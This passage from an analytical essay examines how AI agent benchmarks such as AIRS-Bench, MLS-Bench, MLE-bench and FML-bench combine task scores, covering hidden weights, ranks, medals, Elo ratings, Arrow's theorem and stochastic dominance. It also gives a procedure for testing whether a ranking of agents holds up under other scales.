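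Other rules become possible once some comparisons between people make sense. In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed that if only gains and losses are comparable, an impartial rule that responds to everyone's gains has to add up utilities, as utilitarianism does. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) surveys the case for utilitarianism more widely. In 1980 Kevin Roberts worked out which rules remain possible when people's levels of welfare are comparable but their gains are not, and when both are comparable. These results translate to tasks as follows.

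| What the tasks' scores have in common | Rule for ranking agents |
|---|---|
| Nothing: separate units and arbitrary zeros | One task settles every disagreement |
| A unit, but not a zero | Arithmetic mean |
| A true zero on each task, but no common unit | Geometric mean |
| The order of levels across tasks, but no unit | Score at a fixed position, such as the lowest or the median |
| A unit and a zero | Arithmetic mean, possibly adjusted for unevenness |

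The last row allows many rules, including taking the lowest score or the median. With n tasks, a designer could also take the arithmetic mean and subtract 1/n of the gap between an agent's best and worst scores. Subtracting a larger share could rank an agent below another that does worse on every task.

Normalized scores have the same 0 and 1 on every task only because the designer chose a floor and a reference point for each. If we regard those anchors as arbitrary, the scores belong in the first row, where no rule can treat the tasks alike. If we accept them as equivalent across tasks, the scores belong in the last row and we can use the arithmetic mean, but we have no more reason to use it than to use the lowest score. Measurement theory alone therefore can't justify the usual benchmark average. The designer also has to argue that the anchors represent comparable achievements and that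 strength on one task should make up for weakness on another.

### The weights hidden in AIRS-Bench

AIRS-Bench reports an arithmetic mean of log-distance scores, which ranks agents by a geometric mean in disguise. On a given task, let d be the agent's distance from a perfect result, D the distance of the worst valid run, and H the distance of the best published human result. The formula that Lupidi and colleagues use becomes

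score = log₁₀(D/d) / log₁₀(D/H) = w log₁₀ D − w log₁₀ d, where w = 1/log₁₀(D/H)

The term w log₁₀ D is the same for every agent. The agent with the highest average over n tasks is therefore the one with the smallest value of

d₁^w₁ × d₂^w₂ × … × dₙ^wₙ

For valid runs, this is a weighted geometric mean of distances, apart from a root that doesn't affect the order. A failed run scores 0, so it counts as if its distance were D.

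The weight w grows as D approaches H, so a task counts most when the ratio of its worst run's distance from perfection to the published result's distance is near 1. The next table shows the weights of five tasks, using floors inferred from published scores. The last column shows how much an agent's score rises when the agent removes a tenth of its remaining distance from perfection.

| Task | D/H | Weight | Gain from removing a tenth of the distance |
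|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 1.23 | 11.1 | 0.51 |
| ELI5 (open-ended questions) | 1.37 | 7.3 | 0.34 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 5.5 | 1.3 | 0.06 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 17 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Web traffic forecasting | about 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.07 | 0.003 |

The code generation task has about 160 times the weight of the web traffic task. Part of that difference is reasonable, because without a large weight the code generation task would hardly affect the average. To close a tenth of the gap between the published code generation score of 0.187 and 1, an agent would have to reach 0.268, which means solving over 40% more problems.

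The small weight on web traffic is harder to defend because it comes from one very bad forecast. If the worst error had been 100 instead of hundreds of trillions, the weight would be 0.45. With the current weight, an agent that halves its web traffic error gains 0.02 on that task, less than the 0.03 it would gain on Winogrande by making 5% fewer mistakes.

The weights also remove the main advantage of Fleming and Wallace's method. If a benchmark averaged log₁₀(D/d) without dividing by log₁₀(D/H), neither the floor nor the published result would affect the ranking of agents with only valid runs. Dividing makes scores easier to read, because a human result scores 1 on every task, but the ranking then depends on both anchors.

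### Transforming before or after averaging

Each agent attempts a task several times, so evaluators must also choose whether to score each run and average the scores, or average the raw results and score that average. Both methods give the same result with the linear min-max score, but usually not with other transforms.

Suppose one agent's two runs on the arithmetic task reach accuracies of 0.99 and 0.50, while another agent reaches 0.85 twice. The table uses the log-distance score with a floor of 0 and the published accuracy of 0.942.

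| Calculation | Runs of 0.99 and 0.50 | Runs of 0.85 and 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Score each run, then average | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Average the accuracies, then score | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Score the best run | 1.62 | 0.67 |

Lupidi and colleagues score each run before averaging, which puts the erratic agent well ahead, whereas averaging the accuracies first puts it well behind. For accuracies, scoring first always helps erratic agents, because the log-distance curve gets steeper as accuracy rises, so an excellent run adds more than an equally unusual bad run takes away. A curve that flattens out, such as the one MLS-Bench uses for metrics with no best possible value, favors steady agents instead.

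The right calculation depends on how someone will use the agent. For a user who runs it once and keeps the result, the average value of the possible results matters. Scoring each run before averaging estimates that value, but only if the transform measures value to the user. Averaging accuracies first describes a typical run in the task's own units, and the transform then only converts that average to a different scale.

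Taking the best run avoids the problem of order, since the run with the highest raw score also has the highest transformed score. The same is true of the median of an odd number of runs. But the best score depends on how many runs the agent gets. If the erratic agent is equally likely to reach 0.99 or 0.50 on each run, its expected best accuracy is 0.745 with one run, 0.87 with two and 0.99 with ten. It trails the steady agent with one run and leads with two, so comparing best runs is fair only if both agents get the same number of runs.

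### When one failure cancels everything

Each task in MLS-Bench has several settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and a setting can have several metrics. Lyu and colleagues take a weighted arithmetic mean of the metrics within each setting, using weights that people assigned, then a geometric mean across the task's settings. They use the geometric mean because the benchmark is meant to reward methods that work generally, and a method should not be able to "compensate for failure on one generalization setting by exploiting another".

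A method that scores 0.6 in three settings has a task score of 0.6. One that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has the same arithmetic mean, but its task score is 0. If its lowest score were 0.01, its task score would be 0.20, so a tiny difference near zero can change the task score more than a large difference between higher scores.

The geometric mean also gives the settings unequal influence. If each of K settings has one metric scored on the power curve p^γ, where p is the share of the distance that the agent's method covers, the task score is

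(p₁^γ₁ × … × p_K^γ_K)^(1/K)

Up to a power that is the same for every agent, this is a geometric mean of the shares weighted by γ, which is largest where the best human method is closest to perfect. If that method covers two thirds of the distance, γ is 1.71, and an agent that covers a tenth less than before loses 16% of its score in that setting. If the method covers nine tenths, γ is 6.58, and the same reduction halves the agent's score.

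In MLS-Bench, a score of 0 is the result of the weakest supplied human method, and Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose strong methods. An agent's method could therefore match the weakest of them in one setting, beat the best of them in every other, and still get the same task score as a method that is useless everywhere. Penalizing a 0 this harshly would make sense if it meant that the method had failed.

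This zero depends on which methods the designers included, so their choice can also change the order of agents. For example, if agent A scores 0.90 and 0.08 in two settings on a linear scale and agent B scores 0.30 in both, B has the higher geometric mean, 0.30 to 0.27. If the designers add a weaker human method that lowers the zero by 0.10 in each setting, A's scores become 1.00 and 0.18, B's become 0.40 in both, and A leads by 0.42 to 0.40. These figures ignore the change in unit, which can't affect the order of geometric means. A trivial method, such as random guessing, would be a better zero for this purpose, because a method that does no better than chance in one setting really has failed to generalize.

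## Ranks, medals and ratings in place of scores

A benchmark designer can avoid choosing a transform and two anchors by recording only who did better on each task. The designer can then average each agent's ranks, count its wins, place it on a human leaderboard or fit a rating to its results. Any increasing transform of a task's metric leaves these scores unchanged, but they omit the size of each lead, and many depend on which other agents took part.

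### Average ranks and win rates

Suppose that K agents attempt N tasks, and let rₜ(A) be agent A's rank on task t, where 1 is best. A's average rank is

(1/N) Σ rₜ(A)

The pairwise win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that an agent wins. *FML-bench* defines it as

win rate of A = (number of pairs of an opponent and a task where A does strictly better) / ((K − 1) × N)

If there are no ties, an agent's rank on a task is 1 plus the number of agents that beat it there. The two measures are therefore equivalent:

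average rank = 1 + (K − 1) × (1 − win rate)

An increasing transform never changes which of two results is better, so it leaves all ranks and wins unchanged, and no task needs a floor or a reference point.

Ranking removes the effect of the score transform only if the designer ranks individual results. If the designer ranks averages over several runs, the transform can still affect the ranking by changing which agent has the higher average. *FML-bench* appears to avoid this problem by comparing runs one at a time. Its two leading agents have win rates of 58.5% and 57.4%, which match 158 and 155 wins out of 270 comparisons (18 tasks × three rounds × five opponents).

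Ranks leave out the size of a win, as results on the same benchmark show. AIDE, which searches a tree of candidate programs, has a mean normalized improvement of 0.178, compared with 0.151 for OpenEvolve, which evolves a population of programs. But in a comparison of seven agents, AIDE has the lower win rate, 49.4% to 52.8%. AIDE's lead in the mean comes entirely from a privacy task, where it averaged 0.530 and OpenEvolve averaged 0.032. Without that task, the means would be 0.157 for AIDE and 0.158 for OpenEvolve. The win rate counts a win on the privacy task the same as a win on an image task where the two agents averaged 0.044 and 0.043.

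Neither measure is clearly better here. The mean weights a large success correctly only if a gain of 0.5 on the privacy metric is worth ten gains of 0.05 on other metrics. The win rate doesn't depend on that assumption, but it counts differences that could easily be due to chance as full wins.

Ranks within a panel also can't show progress, because if there are no ties, the average rank of all K agents is always (K + 1)/2, however good or bad they are.

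### Places on a human leaderboard

Comparing agents with a fixed group of people avoids this last problem. MLE-bench, a benchmark built from 75 past Kaggle competitions, makes this possible because each competition has a leaderboard of human entries. If an agent's result would rank R-th among N entries, its percentile is

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

An agent that ranks 101st among 1,001 entries is at the 90th percentile. The medal rate is the share of runs that reach the leaderboard cutoff for a bronze, silver or gold medal. Ranks, percentiles and medals all stay the same if the designer applies the same increasing transform to every score in a competition.

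A percentile is in effect a normalized score with a floor at the worst human entry and a reference point at the best. It measures the share of people that a result beats, so the same gain in raw score raises it more where many people have similar scores than where few do. The distribution of human scores, rather than a designer, therefore determines the transform and anchors, and it can change which of two agents has the higher average percentile. Suppose agent A beats agent B in one competition and loses to it in another. If 30% of the human entries fall between them in the first and 10% in the second, A has the higher average. If the percentages are reversed, B does.

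### When medals and percentiles disagree

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report both kinds of score for AIRA2 and its competitors on MLE-bench-30, a set of 30 MLE-bench competitions. The table gives results for five of the systems after 24 hours, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Agent | GPUs | Mean percentile | Bronze or better (%) | Silver or better (%) | Gold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
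| AIRA2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 8 | 81.5 (3.2) | 72.2 (4.7) | 65.6 (5.0) | 41.1 (5.2) |
| CobraAgent | 1 | 72.7 (0.7) | 78.9 (1.1) | 53.3 (3.8) | 16.7 (3.3) |
| AIRA2 (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 8 | 71.8 (3.5) | 57.8 (5.2) | 50.0 (5.3) | 32.2 (5.0) |
| MARS+ | 2 | 69.9 (0.2) | 64.4 (1.1) | 51.1 (2.9) | 24.4 (2.2) |
| FM-Agent 2.0 | 1 | 69.6 (2.2) | 61.1 (2.9) | 57.8 (2.9) | 36.7 (3.3) |

CobraAgent has the highest rate of bronze or better but the lowest rate of gold. Compared with FM-Agent 2.0, its rate of bronze or better is 17.8 percentage points higher and its gold rate is 20.0 points lower.

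Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The published standard errors imply standard errors of about 3.1 and 4.7 points for the two differences. These may understate the uncertainty, because the errors for CobraAgent and FM-Agent seem to reflect only the spread among three repetitions of the whole benchmark, while AIRA2's match what one would get by treating its 90 runs as separate trials. Treating the other two agents' runs the same way raises the standard errors of the differences to about 6.7 and 6.4 points, but each gap is still more than two and a half times its standard error.

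The medal counts explain the reversal. If each agent made three runs per competition, CobraAgent earned 15 gold, 33 silver and 23 bronze medals in 90 runs, while FM-Agent earned 33 gold, 19 silver and 3 bronze. FM-Agent fails to win a medal more often than CobraAgent does, but its medals are usually gold.

A points system doesn't settle which agent is better, because the leader depends on the points chosen. FM-Agent leads by 140 to 134 if bronze, silver and gold are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, but CobraAgent leads by 205 to 195 if they are worth 2, 3 and 4. The steps between medals are the same in both systems, which differ only in how much a medal is worth compared with no medal.

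The better version of AIRA2 beats FM-Agent at all three cutoffs, so it would still beat it under any points system that gives more points for better medals. It leads CobraAgent by 8.8 points on mean percentile but trails it by 6.7 points on bronze or better. The bronze gap is within the noise. The percentile gap is 2.7 times its standard error based on the published figures, but just under twice its standard error if CobraAgent's runs vary as much as AIRA2's.

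### Is percentile the better measure?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues use percentile as their main measure for three reasons. It is continuous, so it allows finer comparisons. It reflects the full range of performance, whereas a medal rate wouldn't register an improvement from the 5th percentile to the 55th. It also avoids the noise from results close to a medal cutoff.

The first two reasons are convincing for weak results. In six of the 30 competitions, AIRA2's average after 24 hours was below the 50th percentile, and a medal rate would show little of any improvement there. The argument about noise has less support in the table. AIRA2's standard error is smaller for percentile than for bronze or better (3.2 against 4.7), but the 24-hour results of all the systems the paper compares also span a smaller range on percentile (42 points against 53).

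Percentiles can also hide improvement at the top. The better version of AIRA2 averaged the 100th percentile in eight competitions after 24 hours, so its percentile in those competitions could not rise further. Between 24 and 72 hours, its mean percentile across all competitions rose only from 81.5 to 83.1, while its gold rate rose from 41.1% to 52.2%. The gold rate is more informative about whether agents can match the best human competitors.

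Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that gains become harder at higher percentiles because the remaining human competitors are more skilled. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for averaging percentiles, because an average gives the same weight to a rise from 50 to 60 as to a rise from 90 to 100.

The choice of measure matters less than the difference in hardware. AIRA2 ran on eight GPUs and CobraAgent on one, so in 24 hours AIRA2 used 192 GPU-hours and CobraAgent used 24. After three hours, when AIRA2 had also used 24 GPU-hours, its mean percentile was 71.7, slightly below CobraAgent's 72.7. Its rate of bronze or better was lower than CobraAgent's (54.4% against 78.9%), but its gold rate was higher (28.9% against 16.7%).

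FM-Agent is a closer comparison because it used one GPU and the same language model as the weaker version of AIRA2. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues restricted that version to one GPU for 24 hours, it reached a mean percentile of 56.8 and a gold rate of 20.0%, compared with FM-Agent's 69.6 and 36.7%. AIRA2 was at some disadvantage, since it is designed for many GPUs and sets aside 20% of the training data to choose among its solutions. Still, the table can't show that AIRA2's search method is better than its competitors'.

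### Majority cycles

With no human leaderboard, a designer might simply say that A beats B overall if A does better on more tasks. This rule uses only ranks, and no third agent can affect the comparison. But it can fail to produce a ranking at all, as in this example:

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Agent A beats Agent B on Tasks 1 and 3, B beats Agent C on Tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on Tasks 2 and 3. Each agent loses to another on two of the three tasks, so none can be ranked first. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in voters' preferences in 1785.

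Cycles also occur in real benchmarks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared 23 language models on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. They ranked one model above another if it did better on a majority of metrics such as accuracy and response time. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They searched for such cycles and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this doesn't show that cycles affect most comparisons. Accuracy and speed often conflict, so cycles may be less common among tasks that all measure research performance.

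The average results in *FML-bench* contain a cycle when agents are compared by the number of tasks each wins. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the result, beats the tree-search agent The AI Scientist v2 on nine tasks and loses on eight, with one tie. The AI Scientist v2 beats OpenEvolve by eleven tasks to six, also with one tie. But OpenEvolve beats Autoresearch by ten tasks to eight. Autoresearch leads The AI Scientist v2 by only one task, so repeating the experiment might remove the cycle.

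### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, which dates from 1950, shows that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. In a benchmark, the tasks are the voters and the agents are the candidates. With at least two tasks and three agents, no rule that uses only the tasks' rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

- **Social ordering:** the rule always produces a complete ranking without cycles, though it may include ties.
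- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if A beats B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on which of them does better on each task, not on how any other agent does.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task decides every comparison on which it has a clear winner.

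Majority voting fails the first condition. Ranking agents by their results on one chosen task meets the first four conditions but fails the last. Average rank violates independence, as the following example with ten tasks shows.

| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

If only A and B take part, A wins six tasks to B's four and has the better average rank, 1.4 to 1.6. Once C joins, A's average rank is 1.9 and B's is 1.7, so B leads, even though A and B's results against each other are the same on every task. The lead changes because C finishes behind B and ahead of A on four tasks, which pushes A down to third place on those tasks.

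The effect also occurs in real data. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on a world history test by averaging their ranks for accuracy, response time and answer length. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than any of the others. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, and GPT-3.5, which had ranked below it, moved above it. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

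In *FML-bench*, The AI Scientist v2 led Autoresearch in win rate, 58.5% to 57.4%, until the benchmark's developers added a seventh agent of their own. The two then tied at 56.2%. The percentages imply that The AI Scientist v2 won 24 of its 54 comparisons with the new agent and Autoresearch won 27, which erased The AI Scientist v2's earlier lead of three wins.

An average of min-max scores avoids such reversals if its anchors are fixed. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the average uses the size of each lead as well as the order. But the designer must then justify putting all tasks on a common scale, which ranks were meant to avoid.

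Percentiles on a fixed human leaderboard also don't change when a new agent joins. They add information about how many people finished between two agents. Formally, those people are other candidates whose results affect the comparison, but they stay the same from one evaluation to the next.

### Voting rules for benchmarks

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) objects that the usual practice of averaging scores over tasks ignores the relative order of systems and depends on absolute differences between scores. It proposes rules from voting theory instead. The objection is sound when the metrics have no common unit, but Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings satisfies every desirable condition, so the benchmark's designer must still choose which defect to accept.

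*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that benchmark designers usually aim for one complete ranking despite the theorem. It quotes earlier researchers who called the choice of a method for reaching consensus "crucial and at the same time highly subjective". Gordienko and colleagues discuss a 2024 analysis by Zhang and Hardt, which found a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking. This is a problem for research benchmarks, whose designers often choose tasks for their variety.

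Gordienko and colleagues instead drop the requirement that a rule work for every possible combination of rankings. They prove that majority voting among metrics gives a well-behaved ranking if the metrics' rankings have certain structures. One such structure is single-peakedness, where the models can be arranged on a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. With only three models, this means that at least one of them is never ranked last by any metric.

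Of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested on MMLU, 1,426 (41%) had single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects. Majority voting is therefore safe in many cases, but a designer has to check that the rankings are single-peaked, and a new agent could break the pattern. The three agents in the *FML-bench* cycle don't meet the condition, because each comes last among the three on at least one task.

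### Ratings fitted to wins

Ratings offer another way to summarize wins. The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent a strength θ and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve with different units:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

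On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Traditional Elo systems update ratings after each game, while a Bradley-Terry model uses all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter. AIRS-Bench publishes ratings of this kind alongside its normalized scores.

The model's main advantage over a win rate is that it accounts for the strength of each agent's opponents. This is useful if some agents have attempted only some of the tasks or faced only some of the other agents. The advantage disappears if every pair has met equally often. The best-fitting strengths make each agent's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so in that case the agents rank by total wins.

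Bradley-Terry ratings can therefore change when agents join, just as average ranks can. In the ten-task example, A beats B six times out of ten, which gives A a lead of 70 Elo points. With C included, A has 11 wins, B has 13 and C has 6. The fitted ratings put B ahead of A by 49 points, although A still wins most of their direct comparisons.

The model causes this because it describes each agent by a single number, so it can't represent an opponent that is unusually difficult for A but easy for B. In the three-task cycle, every agent has three wins and three losses, so all three receive the same rating. The model then predicts that each has a 50% chance against the next, but each actually beats the next on two of the three tasks.

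A rating gap measures how consistently one agent beats another, not by how much. If agent A beats agent B on nine tasks out of ten, the gap is 382 points whether A wins those nine by one correct answer in 300 or by answering twice as many questions correctly as B. If A wins on every task, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Designers can prevent this by adding a few imaginary draws or a similar correction, but that correction then determines the size of the gap.

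### Ratings against human contestants

An agent can also be rated by how it ranks against people. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) tested language models on 40 past programming contests, each typically with about 1,000 human participants. The contests posed optimization problems that have no known exact solution, such as planning delivery routes. The benchmark finds the rank a model's program would have earned on the original leaderboard, then uses an Elo-like method to convert it to a "performance" value, usually between 0 and 3,500. This value is roughly the rating of a contestant who would be expected to finish in that place.

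This rating falls between a rank and a score. It is calculated from a rank, so it doesn't depend on a contest's units, but equal gains in rating don't correspond to equal numbers of places. Imajuku and colleagues give the human percentile for several average performances. A gain of 135 points, from 1,217 to 1,352, moves a system past about 15% of the human contestants. Passing the next 15% takes another 168 points, and the 15% after that takes 359. Improvements near the top therefore count for more than they would on a percentile scale. The rating reflects how rare a strong result is among people, but not how much shorter the delivery routes were.

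Using ranks also leaves some choices of scale within a contest. Most contests add up a program's scores over many test cases before ranking the participants. Some instead divide each score by the best participant's score, or the best score by each participant's, and at least one ranks participants on each case. These methods could produce different final rankings.

Which model ranks higher can also depend on how results from different contests are combined. Imajuku and colleagues report both the average performance and the official contest rating, which rewards high results without penalizing low ones. When models had to solve the problems without repeated refinement, o4-mini-high had a slightly higher average than Gemini 2.5 Pro (both from 2025), 841 to 832, but a much lower rating, 1,194 to 1,373. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a performance of 1,600 in 5% of the contests, which o4-mini-high never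 did, but it also fell below 400 more often.

Imajuku and colleagues recommend comparing AI systems by average performance rather than the official rating. The rating is meant to encourage people to enter contests and take risks, whereas an AI system attempts a fixed set of problems. Their results support this advice. After four hours of refinement, o4-mini-high's rating of 2,104 placed it in the top 11.8% of human contestants, but its average performance placed it only in the top 22.3%. It reached a performance of 1,600 in 32.5% of contests, compared with 56.2% for people with similar ratings.

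### From ranks back to scores

Even a rating against people doesn't measure how far an agent has advanced beyond existing work. *InnoGym* defines performance gain as the difference between a new solution's score and the best known score. A rank doesn't show the size of that difference, because a new record ranks first whether it beats the old one by 0.1% or 50%.

Three of the 18 tasks in *InnoGym* come from the ROADEF challenges, a series of optimization competitions whose leaderboards used rank-based scores. *InnoGym* converts these to absolute scores by fixing the best and worst public results as constants and applying a logarithmic normalization to the raw values. A new solution can then receive a score without changing anyone else's.

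To check the conversion, the designers compared the new order of the solutions with the original ranking. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was between 0.960 and 0.982. Kendall's correlation, which is based on the share of pairs in the same order, was between 0.859 and 0.924, which means the conversion reversed between 4% and 7% of the pairs if there were no ties. A single increasing transform can't reverse any pair, so the reversals probably arose when the designers combined results from several problem instances within a competition.

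The high correlations show that the new scores largely preserve the old order. The conversion was meant to give the right size for an advance, and the correlations do not show that the logarithm does this. Scores based on the raw values or their square roots might correlate equally well, yet give quite different gains for the same record-breaking solution.

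## Testing whether a ranking of agents holds up

Anyone who has a benchmark's raw results can test a ranking without running the agents again, by recomputing it on other scales. The test has six steps:

1. Write down the exact claim, including the agents, the tasks and the quantity compared.
2. Check whether one agent did at least as well as the other on every task. If it did, no increasing transform can put it behind.
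3. List the transforms, anchors, rules for failed runs and averages that someone could reasonably defend, before looking at their effect on the ranking.
4. Recompute the ranking with each combination.
5. Count the pairs of agents that change places by more than sampling noise.
6. Find the smallest change of scale that would reverse the claim.

The exact wording of a claim about a ranking matters because one version can be true while a similar one is false. Pinchuk reports that MiniMax-M2.1 had the best score on all four Kaggle competitions, based on each model's best normalized score across three time limits. At the 20-minute limit alone, it lost the bank-customer competition to GPT OSS 120B and another to GLM-4.6, so the claim that it is the best model at 20 minutes can be true only on average across the competitions.

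### Leads that no transform can reverse

Agent A dominates agent B if A does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. To see why dominance matters, suppose that each of n tasks has its own increasing transform fᵢ, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the agents' raw scores on task i, with higher scores better. Then

(1/n) Σ fᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ (1/n) Σ fᵢ(bᵢ)

for every choice of increasing transforms if and only if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every task.

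One direction is easy to prove. If aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every task i, an increasing transform keeps A's score at least as high as B's on each task, so A's total is also at least as high as B's.

For the other direction, suppose that A does worse than B on some task k. On every other task, choose a transform whose values all lie between 0 and 1, such as 1/(1 + e^(−x)). However well A did on those n − 1 tasks, its total lead there is now less than n − 1. On task k, choose

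f_k(x) = n(x − a_k) / (b_k − a_k)

which is 0 at A's score and n at B's. B then has the higher mean.

A can lose its lead even if the floor is fixed at 0 and the reference point at 1, as long as the scores lie strictly between them. An increasing transform can still bring the two agents' scores almost together on the tasks A wins and push them almost a full point apart on the task A loses.

If each agent wins at least one task, some set of transforms puts A first and another puts B first. But those transforms may be absurd. Suppose A's accuracy is 0.80 and B's is 0.70 on 19 tasks, and B leads 0.81 to 0.80 on the twentieth. To put B ahead, a percentage point on the twentieth task would have to count more than 190 times as much as a point on any other. Such a scale is indefensible, so the later steps of the test check how the agents rank under defensible ones.

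Dominance does occur in practice. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agents that search for information and write research reports, scoring each report by how much of a hidden map of relevant facts it covered. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average coverage in 23 of 24 subject domains. In the other, literature, it came second to o3 Deep Research, with 49.6% to 53.2%. On these domain averages, Opus 5 dominates 14 of its 15 competitors.

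Opus 5 doesn't dominate o3 Deep Research because it trails by 3.6 percentage points in literature, but its leads in the other 23 domains add up to about 186 points. Reversing their order would require rescaling the scores so that literature counts more than 50 times as much as any other domain.

### Dominance with repeated runs

An agent that attempts a task ten times has ten scores, so comparing two agents means comparing two distributions of scores. Agent A's average is at least as high as agent B's under every increasing transform of the scores only if, for every score x, A scores x or higher in at least as large a share of its runs as B does. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

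When both agents have the same number of runs, checking for dominance only requires sorting each agent's scores and comparing the best run with the best, the second best with the second best, and so on. If A scored 0.92, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 while B scored 0.88, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, A is at least as high in every position, so it leads on any increasing scale. If A's worst run had been 0.30, B would have the better worst run, and a transform that penalized low scores heavily enough would put B ahead. Neither the erratic agent, with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.50, nor the steady agent, with 0.85 twice, dominates the other, which is why the log-distance and linear scales ranked them differently.

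The condition follows from a transform that gives 1 to every score of at least x and 0 to every lower score. An agent's mean is then the share of its runs that reach x, so if B reaches some x more often than A, this transform puts B ahead. (The transform is flat on both sides of x, but adding a very slight slope makes it strictly increasing and keeps B ahead.) Any increasing transform can be built from steps of this kind, so if A's share is at least as large as B's at every x, A's mean is at least as high under every increasing transform. With several tasks, each with its own transform, the condition has to hold on every task.

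Crashes count as worse than any valid result. The lowest threshold then measures how often an agent submits anything valid, so an agent that crashes more often than another on a task can't dominate the other agent on that task, however good its valid runs are.

With few runs, apparent dominance may be due to chance. If two identical agents each make n runs and no scores tie, the probability that a given one appears to dominate the other is 1/(n + 1). With ten runs each, one or the other will appear to dominate on a single task 18% of the time. The opposite error is also common, because over 20 tasks a single unlucky run can hide real dominance.

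### Choosing the alternatives in advance

Unless one agent dominates another, a reader who keeps trying transforms will eventually find one that reverses their order. Evaluators should therefore list the alternatives before seeing the results, and justify each one without mentioning any agent. For accuracy, the list might include the raw score and the logarithm of the error rate. The floor could be a trivial method or the worst run in the first evaluation. Failed runs could count as 0 or go into a separate column, and the average could be a mean or a median. These four choices, with two options each, give 16 rankings.

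If 14 of the 16 rankings put A first, the two exceptions are more informative than the count, because they show which choice A's lead depends on. The count does not mean that A has an 88% chance of being the better agent, since the 16 rankings are not a random sample and several of them may be nearly the same.

Few benchmarks publish several versions of their leaderboard. Pinchuk gives six, which use either min-max scores or ranks and combine the time limits in three ways. Pinchuk also releases the run logs.

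An analyst can estimate sampling noise by drawing runs at random, with replacement, from each agent's actual runs on each task, recomputing the scores, and repeating this thousands of times. A reversal is important only if the gap between the two agents exceeds the noise on both scales. CobraAgent and FM-Agent 2.0 swapped places when Hambardzumyan and colleagues counted gold medals instead of all medals, and the gap between them exceeded the noise on both scales.

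The smallest change that reverses a claim can be a number of runs, a task's weight or a position between two transforms. For the last of these, let d be the distance from a perfect result and use the scale

(1 − d^λ) / λ

This is the linear scale when λ = 1, and it approaches the negative logarithm of d as λ approaches 0. For the two invented agents from the first section (accuracies of 0.99 and 0.50 for A, 0.90 and 0.70 for B), B leads when λ is above about 0.63 and A leads when it is below, including on the square-root scale (λ = 0.5). Anyone who ranks B first therefore has to justify using a scale fairly close to raw accuracy.

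### The leading agents in AIRS-Bench

AIRS-Bench is a good test case because Lupidi and colleagues ranked its 14 agents in more than one way. Each agent uses one of three scaffolds. A one-shot agent gets one attempt to write a program, a greedy agent builds a tree of candidate programs and improves the most promising one, and a ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and running code in a single sequence. The table gives each agent's mean log-distance score and Elo rating.

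| Agent | Mean log-distance score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy gpt-oss-120b | 0.402 | 1,122 |
| Greedy gpt-oss-20b | 0.400 | 1,116 |
| Greedy o3-mini | 0.391 | 1,146 |
| Greedy GPT-4o | 0.309 | 1,052 |
| ReAct CWM | 0.302 | 1,076 |
| Greedy CWM | 0.287 | 1,036 |
| Greedy Devstral | 0.179 | 908 |
| ReAct GPT-4o | 0.178 | 978 |
| One-shot o3-mini | 0.171 | 947 |
| One-shot gpt-oss-120b | 0.161 | 857 |
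| One-shot gpt-oss-20b | 0.077 | 789 |
| One-shot GPT-4o | 0.057 | 793 |
| One-shot CWM | 0.041 | 768 |
| One-shot Devstral | 0.018 | 738 |

The obvious claim to test is that greedy gpt-oss-120b is the best agent. By Elo, o3-mini is first.

Lupidi and colleagues draw 95% confidence intervals around the means but don't report the intervals' values. The crash rate allows a rough estimate of the noise. Greedy gpt-oss-120b submitted a valid result in 80% of its runs, and those valid runs averaged about 0.50. If every valid run scored 0.50 and crashes were equally common on every task, the agent's scores would have a standard deviation of 0.20. With ten runs on each of 20 tasks, the difference between two such agents would have a standard error of 0.02. The standard error would be larger if valid runs varied in score, and smaller if crashes were concentrated on a few tasks.

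The leader's margins of 0.002 and 0.011 are well within that noise. Over 200 runs, a lead of 0.002 totals 0.4 points, so one more crash in place of a typical run would have moved gpt-oss-120b out of first place. Four or five would have put it behind o3-mini. The results therefore support only the claim that these three agents are about equally good and ahead of the rest.

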